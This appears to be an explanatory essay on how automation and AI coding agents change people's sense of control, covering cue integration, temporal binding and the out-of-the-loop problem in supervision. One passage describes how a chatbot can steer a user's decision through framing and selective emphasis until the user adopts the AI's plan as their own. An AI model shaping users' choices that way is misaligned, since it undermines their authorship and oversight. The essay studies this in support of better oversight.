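# How automation changes people's sense of control, and whether this weakens their oversight of AI

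## Supervising a machine and feeling in control of it

The sense of agency is a person's feeling that they are in control of what they do and of what happens as a result. People have this feeling during almost everything they do on purpose, though they rarely notice it. Psychologists have mostly studied it with very simple actions, such as a key press that sets off a tone. With automation, people get results they wanted but did not produce by hand, as when a pilot flies on autopilot or a programmer leaves the coding to an AI agent (software built on a language model that carries out many-step tasks by itself). They may feel more or less in control of those results, and this feeling may or may not affect how well they catch the machine's mistakes.

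Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to build small functions with the help of a coding agent. In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read it, change it, run it on their own examples, question the agent, or just run the supplied checks, which had to pass before they could submit the work. In one version, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but the checks still passed, and rerunning the supplied example would have shown nothing wrong. A test with one approved charge and one refund of the same size would have exposed the error, because the balance should be zero.

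Errors were corrected in three quarters of the attempts at this task and in 8 percent of the attempts at another. Across the study, 43 of 71 hidden errors remained in the finished work, and in 34 of those 43 cases the participant rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A person who approves such code controlled the wording of the request and could edit or reject the result, but they did not choose how the total would treat refunds. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who delegate a task to an agent unavoidably hand over considerable discretion about how to do it, because a request in ordinary language leaves much of the method open. The billing task does not show what the person feels they control, because someone can be confident that code is right without feeling that they brought it about.

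### Feeling, fact and responsibility

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes three things that usually occur together. The first is the fact that a person does something. The second is the sense of agency, which is the person's experience of controlling what follows. The third is a judgement about whether they are responsible, which the person may reach by reasoning from that experience. Actual control, meaning how far a person's choices determine what a system does, is a matter of fact and does not depend on what anyone feels.

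People can feel that they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling that they did it. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) illustrates the first error with St. Louis cab drivers whom a sociologist watched playing dice in the 1960s. They threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. The paper also cites a survey of New York pedestrian crossings, where most of the buttons did nothing because timers ran the lights. Most people who press the buttons don't know this. Anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, is an extreme form of the second error. Patients make movements towards nearby objects and experience those movements as not their own doing. A milder version could occur when someone gives an AI agent a vague request, the agent fills the gap badly, and the person regards the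 result as entirely the agent's work.

Moore also distinguishes a background feeling of agency, which people have without thinking about it, from an explicit judgement of agency. If something unexpected happens just after you act, the background feeling may be missing, yet you may still conclude that you caused it if nobody else was in the room. Researchers can measure the judgement by asking people to rate their control. They can try to measure the feeling indirectly, for example through temporal binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect.

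A person can be responsible for an outcome without feeling in control of it. A court, for example, may convict a defendant who reports no sense of agency over the event. Similarly, a person who approves an AI agent's code is responsible for work they did not write and, as Dissanayake and colleagues observe, may not understand well enough to evaluate.

The sense of agency also comes in degrees, and a person can have it over different parts of the same act. Haggard gives the example of booking an overseas trip by clicking on a travel website. The person directly controls the finger movement and indirectly controls the trip. Someone who clicks "approve" under an AI agent's work has complete control over the click but much less over what the work contains. If asked how much in control they felt, their answer may depend on whether they are thinking of the click or the work.

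### The cues behind the feeling

An agency cue is information that the mind uses to judge whether the person caused something. The intention cue comes from the person's own choice, plan or motor command, before and during the action. For example, someone who decides to open a window because the room is hot already expects to feel cooler. The feedback cue is information about how closely and quickly things follow the person's inputs. It is strong when a cursor keeps pace with the mouse and weak when the cursor lags or drifts. The outcome cue is information about whether the person reached the goal and how well. A cook who takes a well-risen soufflé out of the oven has a good outcome cue, even though the oven did part of the work out of sight. According to the theory of cue integration, the mind combines these cues and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

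All three cues are altered for the programmer in the billing task. The intention cue is reduced to a goal and a few typed sentences, with no plan for the code itself. The feedback cue is poor because lines appear in the file that the programmer did not type, but the outcome cue looks excellent because the checks pass. If people depend on whichever cue seems most reliable, the programmer should draw most of their sense of control from the result, which is misleading when there is a hidden error. This is a prediction from the theory. Dissanayake and colleagues asked about confidence and thoroughness and did not test it.

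### From operating to supervising

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating routine work in process plants and aircraft turns operators into supervisors, who no longer perform the task themselves. They still have to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and losing the routine work makes both duties harder.

Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced when something fails, just as the abnormal process calls for more skill than usual. The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over control to learn what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once in an emergency gets no such time. Vigilance experiments had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for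 more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor had "an impossible task".

The argument applies only in part to AI agents. A programmer can spend an hour reviewing finished code, while the operator of a failing reactor does not have that time. But the programmer, like the operator, lacks the understanding that comes from following the work step by step, and the agent may well have been given the work because it writes code faster than its supervisor can read it.

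How much control a person gives up depends on the level of automation, meaning how many steps of a task (detecting, deciding, carrying out, confirming) the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work slightly differently, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each of these functions can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, an aircraft might gather and analyse data by itself but leave every decision to the pilot.

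*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. An approver steps in only when the agent cannot get past an obstacle, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, but users also influence it. The Decoder reported that new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve about 20 percent of sessions fully automatically, and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

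At higher levels of automation, supervisors tend to become less able to notice a system's failure and take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and have traced it to lapses of vigilance, excessive trust in reliable machines and a poor grasp of what the system is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that, in a simulated control task, people gained most when the machine carried out the actions for them, provided that everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had left the actions to it recovered less well.

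Complacency means that supervisors check an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means that people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves, so they follow wrong recommendations or miss problems the machine did not flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found both problems in novices and experts. Complacency arose when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem, which the company calls approval fatigue. Its coding agent by default asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and after many such requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

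A supervisor's actual control therefore lies largely in the power to take the work back. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how much control users transfer, how much they check afterwards, and whether they recover control when they need to. Recovery depends on noticing that something is wrong. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, and the failures these users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates. Measuring detection requires planting errors and counting how many of them people find and fix, as the billing study did. Oversight is effective if it detects and corrects the system's errors, regardless of how careful the supervisor looks or feels.

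### Three links from automation to oversight

Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues at the French aerospace laboratory Onera connected the two lines of research in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012). They suggested that a weakened sense of agency might help explain the out-of-the-loop problem. They accepted that vigilance, complacency and poor awareness of the system all play a part, but thought that attention to these factors had hidden the prior question of what separates a supervisor who is in control from one who is merely complacent.

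Spelled out, the idea is a chain of three claims:

1. Automation changes the agency cues that a person receives.
2. The changed cues alter the person's sense of agency.
3. The altered sense of agency changes how well the person oversees the machine.

The last claim matters most in practice, but it initially had the least support. Berberian and colleagues had found in early experiments that the feeling of control varied with automation, but testing whether systems that give a stronger sense of agency also yield better performance remained the next step. Four years later, Moore still described a link between the sense of agency and performance as "not yet established".

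When people feel less in control of a system and also oversee it less well, a third factor may have caused both. If a new autopilot stops showing the crew what it is doing, the pilots will probably feel less in control, and they will probably also be slower to spot a fault because they no longer see the information that would reveal it. To show that the feeling itself matters, an experimenter would have to change it while holding constant what people can see and do, and then count the errors they catch. The direction of any effect is also unclear. People who feel little control may disengage, or they may grow wary and check more. People who feel a lot of control may take more care over the result, or they may see no reason to check it again.

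A weaker feeling of control may also be accurate. Someone in the observer's role, who can read a log and press an off-switch, has given up nearly all control over how the work proceeds, so they are right if they report feeling little control. A fall in control ratings as automation rises shows a mistake only if the feeling falls further than the control does. People can also be mistaken by still feeling in control after they have lost it. An interface that made supervisors feel more in charge without giving them any more say would cause this mistake, as pedestrian crossing buttons do when pressing them has no effect.

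## How the mind combines intention, feedback and outcome

Cue integration grew out of a disagreement between two older theories of the sense of agency. The comparator model traces this sense to the signals that move the body, while the theory of apparent mental causation traces it to an inference people draw from what they were thinking and what they then saw happen. Each theory explains some cases well and fails to explain others, and both have difficulty explaining the sense of agency of a person who supervises a machine.

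### The comparator model

When someone reaches for a cup, the goal sets a desired position for the hand, and the brain computes a motor command to move it there. As the command goes to the muscles, a copy of it (the efference copy) goes to an internal model of the arm, which predicts how the arm will move and what the person will see and feel. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive. Haggard describes the comparison as a subtraction. If nothing is left over, the movement went exactly as intended and the person feels that they made it. The brain attributes any remainder to an outside cause.

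Prediction helps control movement, apart from any role in the sense of agency. Sensory feedback is slow, so a motor system that waited for it would correct its errors late. *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) explains that comparing the predicted position with the desired one lets the brain adjust a movement before feedback arrives, while comparing the actual position with the desired one helps it improve later movements. The comparator model derives the sense of agency from a third comparison, between predicted and actual sensations. The model can also explain why people cannot tickle themselves. Moore notes that a touch feels weaker when a person produces it than when it comes from outside.

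Haggard notes that the subtraction gives zero when a person is fully in control, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. The comparator account also does not fit some people with brain damage, described in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*. Their affected hand reaches for objects and grasps them accurately, with no significant mismatch for a comparator to detect, yet they are unaware of these movements as their own actions.

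People can also feel that they have moved when they have not. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) discusses experiments in which Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move. At a higher intensity, they reported that they had moved, although the researchers could detect no movement, so there were no sensations of movement to compare with a prediction. Stimulating a premotor area made the patients move, but they reported no experience of moving.

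The comparator model suits an operator with a joystick, because each hand movement produces a prediction about what the machine will do. It explains much less about a supervisor's sense of control. When a programmer types a request to a coding agent, the efference copy correctly predicts the letters that will appear on the screen, but none of the code that the agent then writes. On this model alone, the programmer should feel agency only over the typing, so any feeling of control over the delegated work must have another source.

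### Apparent mental causation

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, because nobody observes how a thought produces a movement. People notice a thought followed by an act and conclude that the thought caused the act, even though unconscious processes may have caused both. Wegner and Wheatley compare this to watching a tree limb on a windless day. If the limb moved just after you thought it would, and did so again when you looked away, looked back and had the same thought, you would probably feel that you were somehow moving it.

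This inference depends on priority, consistency and exclusivity. Priority means that the thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley estimated the longest possible gap from how long a thought stays in mind, which might be about 3 seconds if the mind wanders freely or up to 30 seconds if short-term memory can hold the thought. A woman who imagines tipping soup over her boss, forgets about it, and then does it days later would probably not experience the act as willed. Consistency means that the act matches the thought. If you expect a tree branch to move and something unrelated happens instead, you don't feel responsible for it. Exclusivity means that there is no other plausible cause, such as another person moving the branch.

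The theory explains how people can feel agency without any motor command. Pacherie describes an experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman in which participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that the hidden person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. Participants who heard each instruction before the hands carried it out felt more agency over the movements, but those who heard it afterwards did not.

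The theory implies that users will have only a weak feeling of authorship over work done by an AI agent. An hour may pass between the request and the result, the result may contain much that the user never thought of, and the agent is another obvious cause of the result.

Pacherie objects that people do many routine and impulsive things without conscious thought beforehand and still experience them as their own. The three conditions can also all hold without producing a feeling of agency. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, add that inferring agency after the event would be too slow. The brain has to separate self-caused sensations from others continuously, and even a tiny delay would make the visual world seem unstable. Crickets make the same separation, presumably without concepts to reason with. Synofzik and colleagues think Wegner's theory mainly describes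 how people judge agency when they reflect on it. They think the comparator model might explain the background feeling of agency but not the judgement.

### Experiments that combined the two

Moore and Haggard (2008), in *Awareness of action*, tested whether temporal binding comes from prediction or from reconstruction afterwards. They varied how often a key press produced a tone. When the tone was very likely, people perceived the press as shifted towards the tone even on trials where no tone came, so the shift must have come from prediction. When the tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only on trials where the tone sounded, so the tone had changed how people perceived the earlier press.

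In *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues*, Moore, Wegner and Haggard (2009) then examined whether outside hints matter more when signals from the motor system are missing. They strapped the right index finger of each of 25 participants to a key. Each trial began with a high or low tone as a prime, a hint that puts a possible effect in mind. In some blocks, participants pressed the key whenever they felt the urge. In others, they relaxed while either a motor or an experimenter using a cord and pulley moved the finger for them. A second tone, which either matched the prime or did not, followed the movement by 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. Participants estimated the interval between the movement and the second tone, and the researchers took shorter estimates to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

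Voluntary presses produced shorter estimates than passive ones, in which someone or something else moved the finger. When the true interval was 400 milliseconds, estimates averaged 245 milliseconds for voluntary presses and 282 for passive ones. Matching primes shortened the estimates for both, but significantly more for passive movements. A further experiment with 24 people used only passive movements. A prime one second before the movement had a strong effect, while a prime ten seconds before it had practically none, which fits Wegner and Wheatley's condition of priority.

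Moore and colleagues proposed that cue integration explains the result. A voluntary press comes with precise information from the motor command, so the prime adds little, whereas in a passive movement the brain has to rely on the prime. The data fit this proposal, but the experiment only compared movements with and without a motor command, so it could not show that the brain weights the cues by any particular rule. The researchers also acknowledged that the two kinds of movement felt different in the finger. Synofzik and colleagues point out that the prime and the effect were the same sound on matching trials, so participants may simply have linked two identical tones in time. That alone would not explain why the primes worked better for passive movements, but it weakens the case that the estimates measured agency.

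### The formula

Moore and Fletcher took a precise weighting rule from research on perception. People who judge an object's size by sight and touch together normally rely more on sight. When experimenters add noise to the visual information, touch gains influence, and the size of the shift agrees with a formula. If σ stands for the standard deviation of a cue (how much its readings scatter), the variance is σ² and the cue's reliability is 1/σ². The weight of cue number i is its own reliability divided by the reliabilities of all the cues added together:

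wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

The combined estimate is the weighted sum of the cues' readings. Its variance is one divided by the sum of the cues' reliabilities, so it is more reliable than any single cue.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare an operator with a supervisor. Each cue gives a reading between 0 ("I had nothing to do with this") and 1 ("I brought this about").

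| Cue | Operator: standard deviation | Operator: weight | Supervisor: standard deviation | Supervisor: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Feedback | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Outcome | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

The outcome cue's weight is its reliability divided by the sum of all three reliabilities. The operator's reliabilities are 100, 25 and about 11 for the outcome, which gives the outcome a weight of about 11/136, or 0.08. The supervisor's are 4, 6.25 and about 11, which gives it a weight of about 0.52. The outcome cue is equally noisy for both people, but it has more weight in the supervisor's estimate because their other cues are poor. If the outcome cue rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the operator's estimate rises by about 0.07 and the supervisor's by about 0.42.

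If all three cues are 0.8, both people estimate their control at 0.8 however they weight the cues, although the supervisor's estimate is less certain. Unreliable cues alone therefore cannot explain why someone would feel less in control under automation. Some of the cues must also be lower, or the person must start out believing that the machine is in charge.

Moore and Fletcher bring in such beliefs with Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with a prior belief. Let A be the proposition that I am the agent, M the evidence from motor prediction and B the evidence from the felt position of the body. Then:

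p(A | M, B) = p(M | A) × p(B | A) × p(A) / p(M, B)

The left side is the probability that I am the agent given both pieces of evidence, which Moore and Fletcher identify with the sense of agency. On the right, p(A) is the prior belief that I am the agent, the two terms before it give how likely the evidence is if I am the agent, and the denominator scales the result to make it a probability.

A prior belief can be added to the numerical example as a fourth cue with its own reliability. Suppose both people hold a prior belief with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its weight is about 0.16 for the operator and 0.54 for the supervisor, and the same improvement in the outcome now raises the operator's estimate by only about 0.06 and the supervisor's by only about 0.19. A supervisor with a firm view, whether "I run this system" or "the machine does everything", should therefore be much less swayed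 by one good result.

### What someone who delegates still intends

A person who delegates gives up some of their intentions and keeps others, so intention is more than the single cue used in the example. Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention sets the overall goal and plan, sometimes long in advance, such as serving guests homemade bread. A proximal intention starts and guides an action in the present situation, such as opening the oven now. A motor intention sets the details of the movement, such as the grip on the oven door, and people are mostly unaware of it.

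Fourneret and Jeannerod showed how little people know about that lowest level. Participants drew a line to a target without seeing their hand, while a computer bent the line on the screen to one side. They corrected for the distortion accurately. Up to about 14 degrees, they did so automatically and reported that their hand had gone where the line on the screen went.

According to Pacherie, how much control people feel depends on a weighted combination of comparisons at all three levels. The results of these comparisons may conflict. For example, someone can carry out every step well and still fail because the plan was bad, or reach the goal despite clumsy execution.

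A person instructing an AI agent keeps the distal intention and leaves most of the detailed choices to the agent, but can still regard the work as their own. Pacherie cites a man who sits on the couch reading a newspaper and truthfully says that he is making bread, because the dough is rising. A user waiting for an agent to finish a web page could similarly say that they are making a web page. But unlike the baker, who knows what the dough will do next, the user may have no idea what the agent will do.

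It is uncertain whether people still feel in control when they control only the goal. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) cites work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over movements did not affect the sense of agency once people controlled the goal. If this holds for AI agents, people who delegate might lose little of the feeling as long as the agent does what they wanted. Pacherie's remarks on tennis suggest otherwise, since a novice may hit exactly the shot they wanted and still feel little control because they have not yet learned to predict what their strokes will do. A supervisor who gets a good result from an unpredictable agent may likewise feel that they caused it without feeling that they controlled it. That would count against the worked example, in which a good outcome is enough to raise the estimate. Researchers could test this by asking people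 separately whether they felt they caused the result and whether they felt they controlled it.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that AI can affect the goal as well. Kong distinguishes agency over movements and their effects from decision-level agency, which is the experience of originating and committing to a choice, whether or not any movement follows. In one experiment Kong cites, people reported about as much agency when they believed that a particular thought had triggered a sound as when they believed that a movement had. A chatbot can influence a decision while the user is still making it, by making some options more prominent, framing the trade-offs and supplying reasons, and can adapt all of this to the user's replies. Someone who asks an assistant what to build, accepts its suggestion and has an agent build it may have originated very little of the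 plan.

Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of their agency over a decision but won't change measures based on the outcome. The paper proposes experiments to test this but reports no data. Ratings may also not reflect the AI's influence. In experiments on choice blindness, participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants accepted it and justified a choice they had not made. Moore and Fletcher suggest that the photograph in the person's hand outweighed their internal record of the choice. Similarly, a user who reads a well-written plan from an AI might come to believe they had it in mind all along, and would then report strong agency over a decision that was largely the AI's.

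### How well the evidence supports the weights

Moore and Fletcher found the case for cue integration convincing but called the evidence "indirect". They proposed adapting the method used in research on sight and touch, by changing the reliability of two agency cues independently and testing whether people's sense of agency changes accordingly.

Researchers have since done part of this with temporal binding. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013) varied the reliability of the tone in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* cites their study as evidence that combining cues shifts the perceived time of the action, but reports arguments that the shift of the outcome has a different origin. Lush and colleagues compared people instead of conditions. According to *Temporal Binding in Multisensory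 and Motor-Sensory Contexts*, they found that people who were less reliable at judging when they acted perceived their actions as shifted further towards the outcome.

*Temporal binding as multisensory integration* (2021) reports two experiments that varied how easily people could place an action and its effect in time. When the action was hard to place and the effect was easy, people perceived the action as shifted more towards the effect, and the effect as shifted less towards the action, than when the action was easy to place and the effect was hard. Cue integration predicts this pattern, although in one experiment the difference in the effect's timing was only a trend. Because the certainty of both events changed at once, the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

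All these experiments measure how precisely people know when something happened, whereas an agency cue is supposed to indicate whether they caused it. A supervisor may know to the second when an agent's code passed its checks and still not know how far their own instructions were responsible. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) also shows that a Bayesian model can produce binding from a judgement of causality alone, without any intention. If this is right, evidence that people weight timing cues by reliability may reveal how people perceive causes in general, but little about agency.

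It is also doubtful whether agency cues meet the formula's requirements. Moore and Fletcher explain that this kind of averaging applies when cues concern the same property in the same units. Sight and touch can both estimate an object's size, for example, but a plan, a lagging cursor and a passed test do not obviously measure one quantity on one scale. Researchers can measure the reliability of timing from the scatter of a person's repeated judgements, as *Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators* does, but they rarely measure the reliability of intention, feedback and outcome cues separately. If they infer a cue's reliability from the same control ratings they want to explain, the theory can fit almost any result. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) adds that it is unclear whether different ways of disrupting a person's choice of action affect one cue or several.

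The formula also assumes that the cues' errors are independent, which Moore and Fletcher warn will not always be true. Independence is especially unlikely when an AI agent reports on its own work, because a single misunderstanding can distort both its progress messages (feedback) and its closing summary (outcome). In the worked example, if the errors in the supervisor's feedback and outcome cues have a correlation of 0.75, the best weight for the feedback cue is zero, because it adds no information to the outcome cue, and the best weight for the outcome cue rises from 0.52 to 0.74. A supervisor who treated the two reports as independent would be more certain than the evidence justified.

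### Predictions for supervisors

If cue integration is correct, good and bad results should change control ratings much more among supervisors than among operators. Testing the theory requires comparing the two roles, because people may take credit for success whatever their role. An effect of results alone, such as the one Wen and colleagues (2015) found when computer assistance improved people's performance, could reflect either cue integration or this general habit.

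Better feedback should make a person's sense of control depend less on the result. For example, if supervisors can follow each of an agent's steps, whether the final checks pass should affect their sense of control less, even if they gain no new power to intervene. A result that only looks good, like the billing code that passed its checks, should raise the sense of control as much as one that is good, if the supervisor cannot tell them apart.

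To test the theory, an experimenter would have to measure the reliability of each cue without using control ratings, change one cue's reliability at a time, and see whether the ratings change as the theory predicts. The theory would be weakened if intention and feedback became clearly less reliable but the outcome's influence did not grow, or if a noisier outcome had as much influence as a clear one. A general fall in control ratings under automation would be only weak evidence for the theory, because other theories also predict it. The comparator model predicts a fall because supervisors issue few motor commands, and apparent mental causation predicts one because the machine is a rival cause.

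## How the sense of agency is measured

Most researchers who test whether automation weakens the sense of agency measure it with either control ratings, in which people rate their own sense of control on a scale, or temporal binding. The choice matters because the two measures can give different results in the same experiment.

### Control ratings

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people whether they caused an effect. Haggard notes that "Did you do that?" is a strange question to put to someone who has just pressed a key with nobody else around. Researchers therefore ask people how strongly they agree that they caused the effect, or how confident they are that they did, and often create some doubt by adding a delay, a distortion or a partner.

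Ratings of agency measure different things depending on how the question is worded. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, asked 78 people how confident they were that their key presses had produced a tone, which is a question about causation. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, asked people who had shared a cursor with a partner whether they felt they were pressing a button intentionally. Someone who pressed a key by accident could be confident that it produced the tone but say the press wasn't intentional, so studies that use different questions can get different results even if their participants felt the same.

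Ratings also reflect what people infer about the cause. In Dewey and Knoblich's experiment, every key press produced a tone. Participants' average confidence that they had caused the tone was 6.99 out of 9 in a task where it came after 50 milliseconds, but 5.90 in a task where the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. They probably took the delay as a sign that something else might be responsible, which is a sensible inference in everyday life but was wrong in this experiment.

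People may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns of this risk and adds that asking about agency might change the experience itself. The risk of people answering to please the researcher is high in automation studies, because participants can easily guess that they are supposed to feel less in control when the autopilot is on.

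### The clock task

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, avoided the question of agency altogether and asked people only when things happened. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Participants watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed it.
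2. In a separate block of trials, they pressed nothing, heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it sounded.
3. In further blocks, each key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. Participants reported the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in another.
4. The researchers subtracted the average error for each event on its own from the average error when the press produced the tone.

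The nine participants placed the key press 6 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 21 milliseconds late when it produced a tone. This shift of 15 milliseconds towards the tone is called action binding. They placed the tone 15 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 31 milliseconds early when their key press had caused it. This shift of 46 milliseconds towards the press is called outcome binding. Together, the two shifts shortened the perceived interval by 61 milliseconds.

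For comparison, the researchers used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make the participant's hand twitch, and played the tone 250 milliseconds later. They also applied the pulse elsewhere on the head, where it made a click but caused no movement.

| What came before the tone | Shift of that event (ms) | Shift of the tone (ms) | Change in perceived interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 later | 46 earlier | 61 shorter |
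| Involuntary twitch | 27 earlier | 31 later | 58 longer |
| Click without movement | 7 earlier | 8 earlier | 1 shorter |

Haggard and colleagues suggested that the mind makes voluntary actions and their effects seem closer together in time, and makes events seem further apart when the person's own agency could not have linked them. However, a magnetically induced twitch is also surprising, and participants had little reason to think that it caused the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this causal reasoning explains the longer perceived interval between twitch and tone more easily than the lack of intention does.

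In a second experiment, 12 students pressed a key and judged when the tone sounded. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, outcome binding was 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 at 450 and 11 at 650. When the delay varied unpredictably, outcome binding fell to 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. An automated system that responds slowly or irregularly could therefore weaken binding even if the operator had as much control as before.

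Attention might also explain part of the effect, since pressing a key could change how people watch the clock. Haggard and colleagues replied that the click had produced almost no shifts. They added that an effect of redirected attention should grow with longer delays, whereas binding shrank. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* has since raised the objection again. Outcome binding averaged 113 and 94 milliseconds in its first two experiments, but was not significant in a third that matched attention between the conditions.

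### Estimating and reproducing intervals

In interval estimation, people say how many milliseconds passed between their action and its effect. They don't have to watch a clock hand, which is hard to do while flying a simulator or following an AI agent's progress. Woolford and Suzuki note that researchers increasingly prefer this method because it works with more complex tasks. Researchers also usually choose it for experiments with machines, including the flight simulations of Berberian and colleagues.

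In interval reproduction, people hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. Suppose someone presses a button, a light comes on 800 milliseconds later, and they hold the key for 600 milliseconds. Their score is the reproduced interval divided by the real one:

600 / 800 = 0.75

Some people always release the key too soon, so a score below 1 does not by itself show binding. The researcher needs a comparison, such as trials in which a motor presses the button with the person's finger. If the same person then reproduces 720 milliseconds, the passive score is 720 / 800 = 0.90, and voluntary action accounts for the 0.15 difference between the passive and active scores. Dewey and Knoblich used differences in milliseconds instead of ratios, and compared key presses with pairs of tones played by a computer. Using their subtraction with the passive trials as the baseline, the binding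 in this example would be 120 milliseconds.

Interval methods yield one number, so they cannot separate action binding from outcome binding. They also may not measure the same thing as the clock method. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, cite a finding by Siebertz and Jansen that people's binding scores on the two methods are uncorrelated. The two methods have also given different results on how binding changes with the delay between action and outcome. In the original clock experiment, outcome binding had almost disappeared at 650 milliseconds, while Dewey and Knoblich found more binding at 1,200 milliseconds than at 200.

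Another difficulty is that people who are unsure of an interval tend to answer near the middle of the range. When Woolford and Suzuki's participants controlled the cursor alone, they estimated a 300-millisecond delay at 314 milliseconds on average and a 700-millisecond delay at 682. When they shared control with a computer, the averages were 341 and 632. An experimenter who used only the short delay might conclude that the computer weakened binding, and one who used only the long delay might conclude the opposite.

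### Results across studies

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) combined 75 published studies that used the clock method. The effect size was modest for action binding and large for outcome binding. The action binding effect was larger when researchers compared more voluntary actions with less voluntary ones. The outcome binding effect also varied with how voluntary the action was, as well as with the sense through which people perceived the outcome, whether the outcome was good or bad, and how long it took to arrive.

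A separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies of agency found a similar division. Areas involved in preparing and controlling movement responded to how voluntary an action was. Other areas responded to the value of the outcome or to its delay, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could affect only outcome binding. The imaging studies measured agency in ways other than binding, so this suggestion is an inference from two sets of studies.

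An earlier meta-analysis of 78 studies by Tanaka and colleagues, described in *Influence of arousal on intentional binding*, linked action binding to whether people could control when the outcome occurred. Outcome binding depended more on whether they could predict the outcome. Automation often makes outcomes better and more predictable while leaving the person less to do. Outcome binding, usually the larger part of the effect, could therefore stay strong or even grow while the person's control shrinks. Action binding seems to better reflect the voluntary part of the effect, but it is small and only the clock method isolates it.

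### Intention or causality

Temporal binding became a popular measure of agency because it seemed to require an intention. Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, argued that it requires only a causal link between two events. Causes and their effects usually occur close together in time, and people perceive time imprecisely. When people take one event to be the cause of another, perceiving the two as closer together can therefore make their estimates of the timing more accurate.

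Buehner asked people to press a button at the moment they expected a light to flash. The flash came a fixed time after one of three events: they pressed another button, a machine pressed that other button with a lever, or a signal light came on that did not cause the flash. In the first experiment, people expected the flash 27 milliseconds too early after their own press, 36 milliseconds too early after the machine's, and 6 milliseconds too late after the signal light. The difference between the person's press and the machine's was not significant, so intending the press did not seem to make people expect the flash any earlier. However, the experiment measured when people expected the flash, which may not be the same as when they perceived it.

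*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong for the real press and the recording, and weaker when the button moved by itself. But in a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves.

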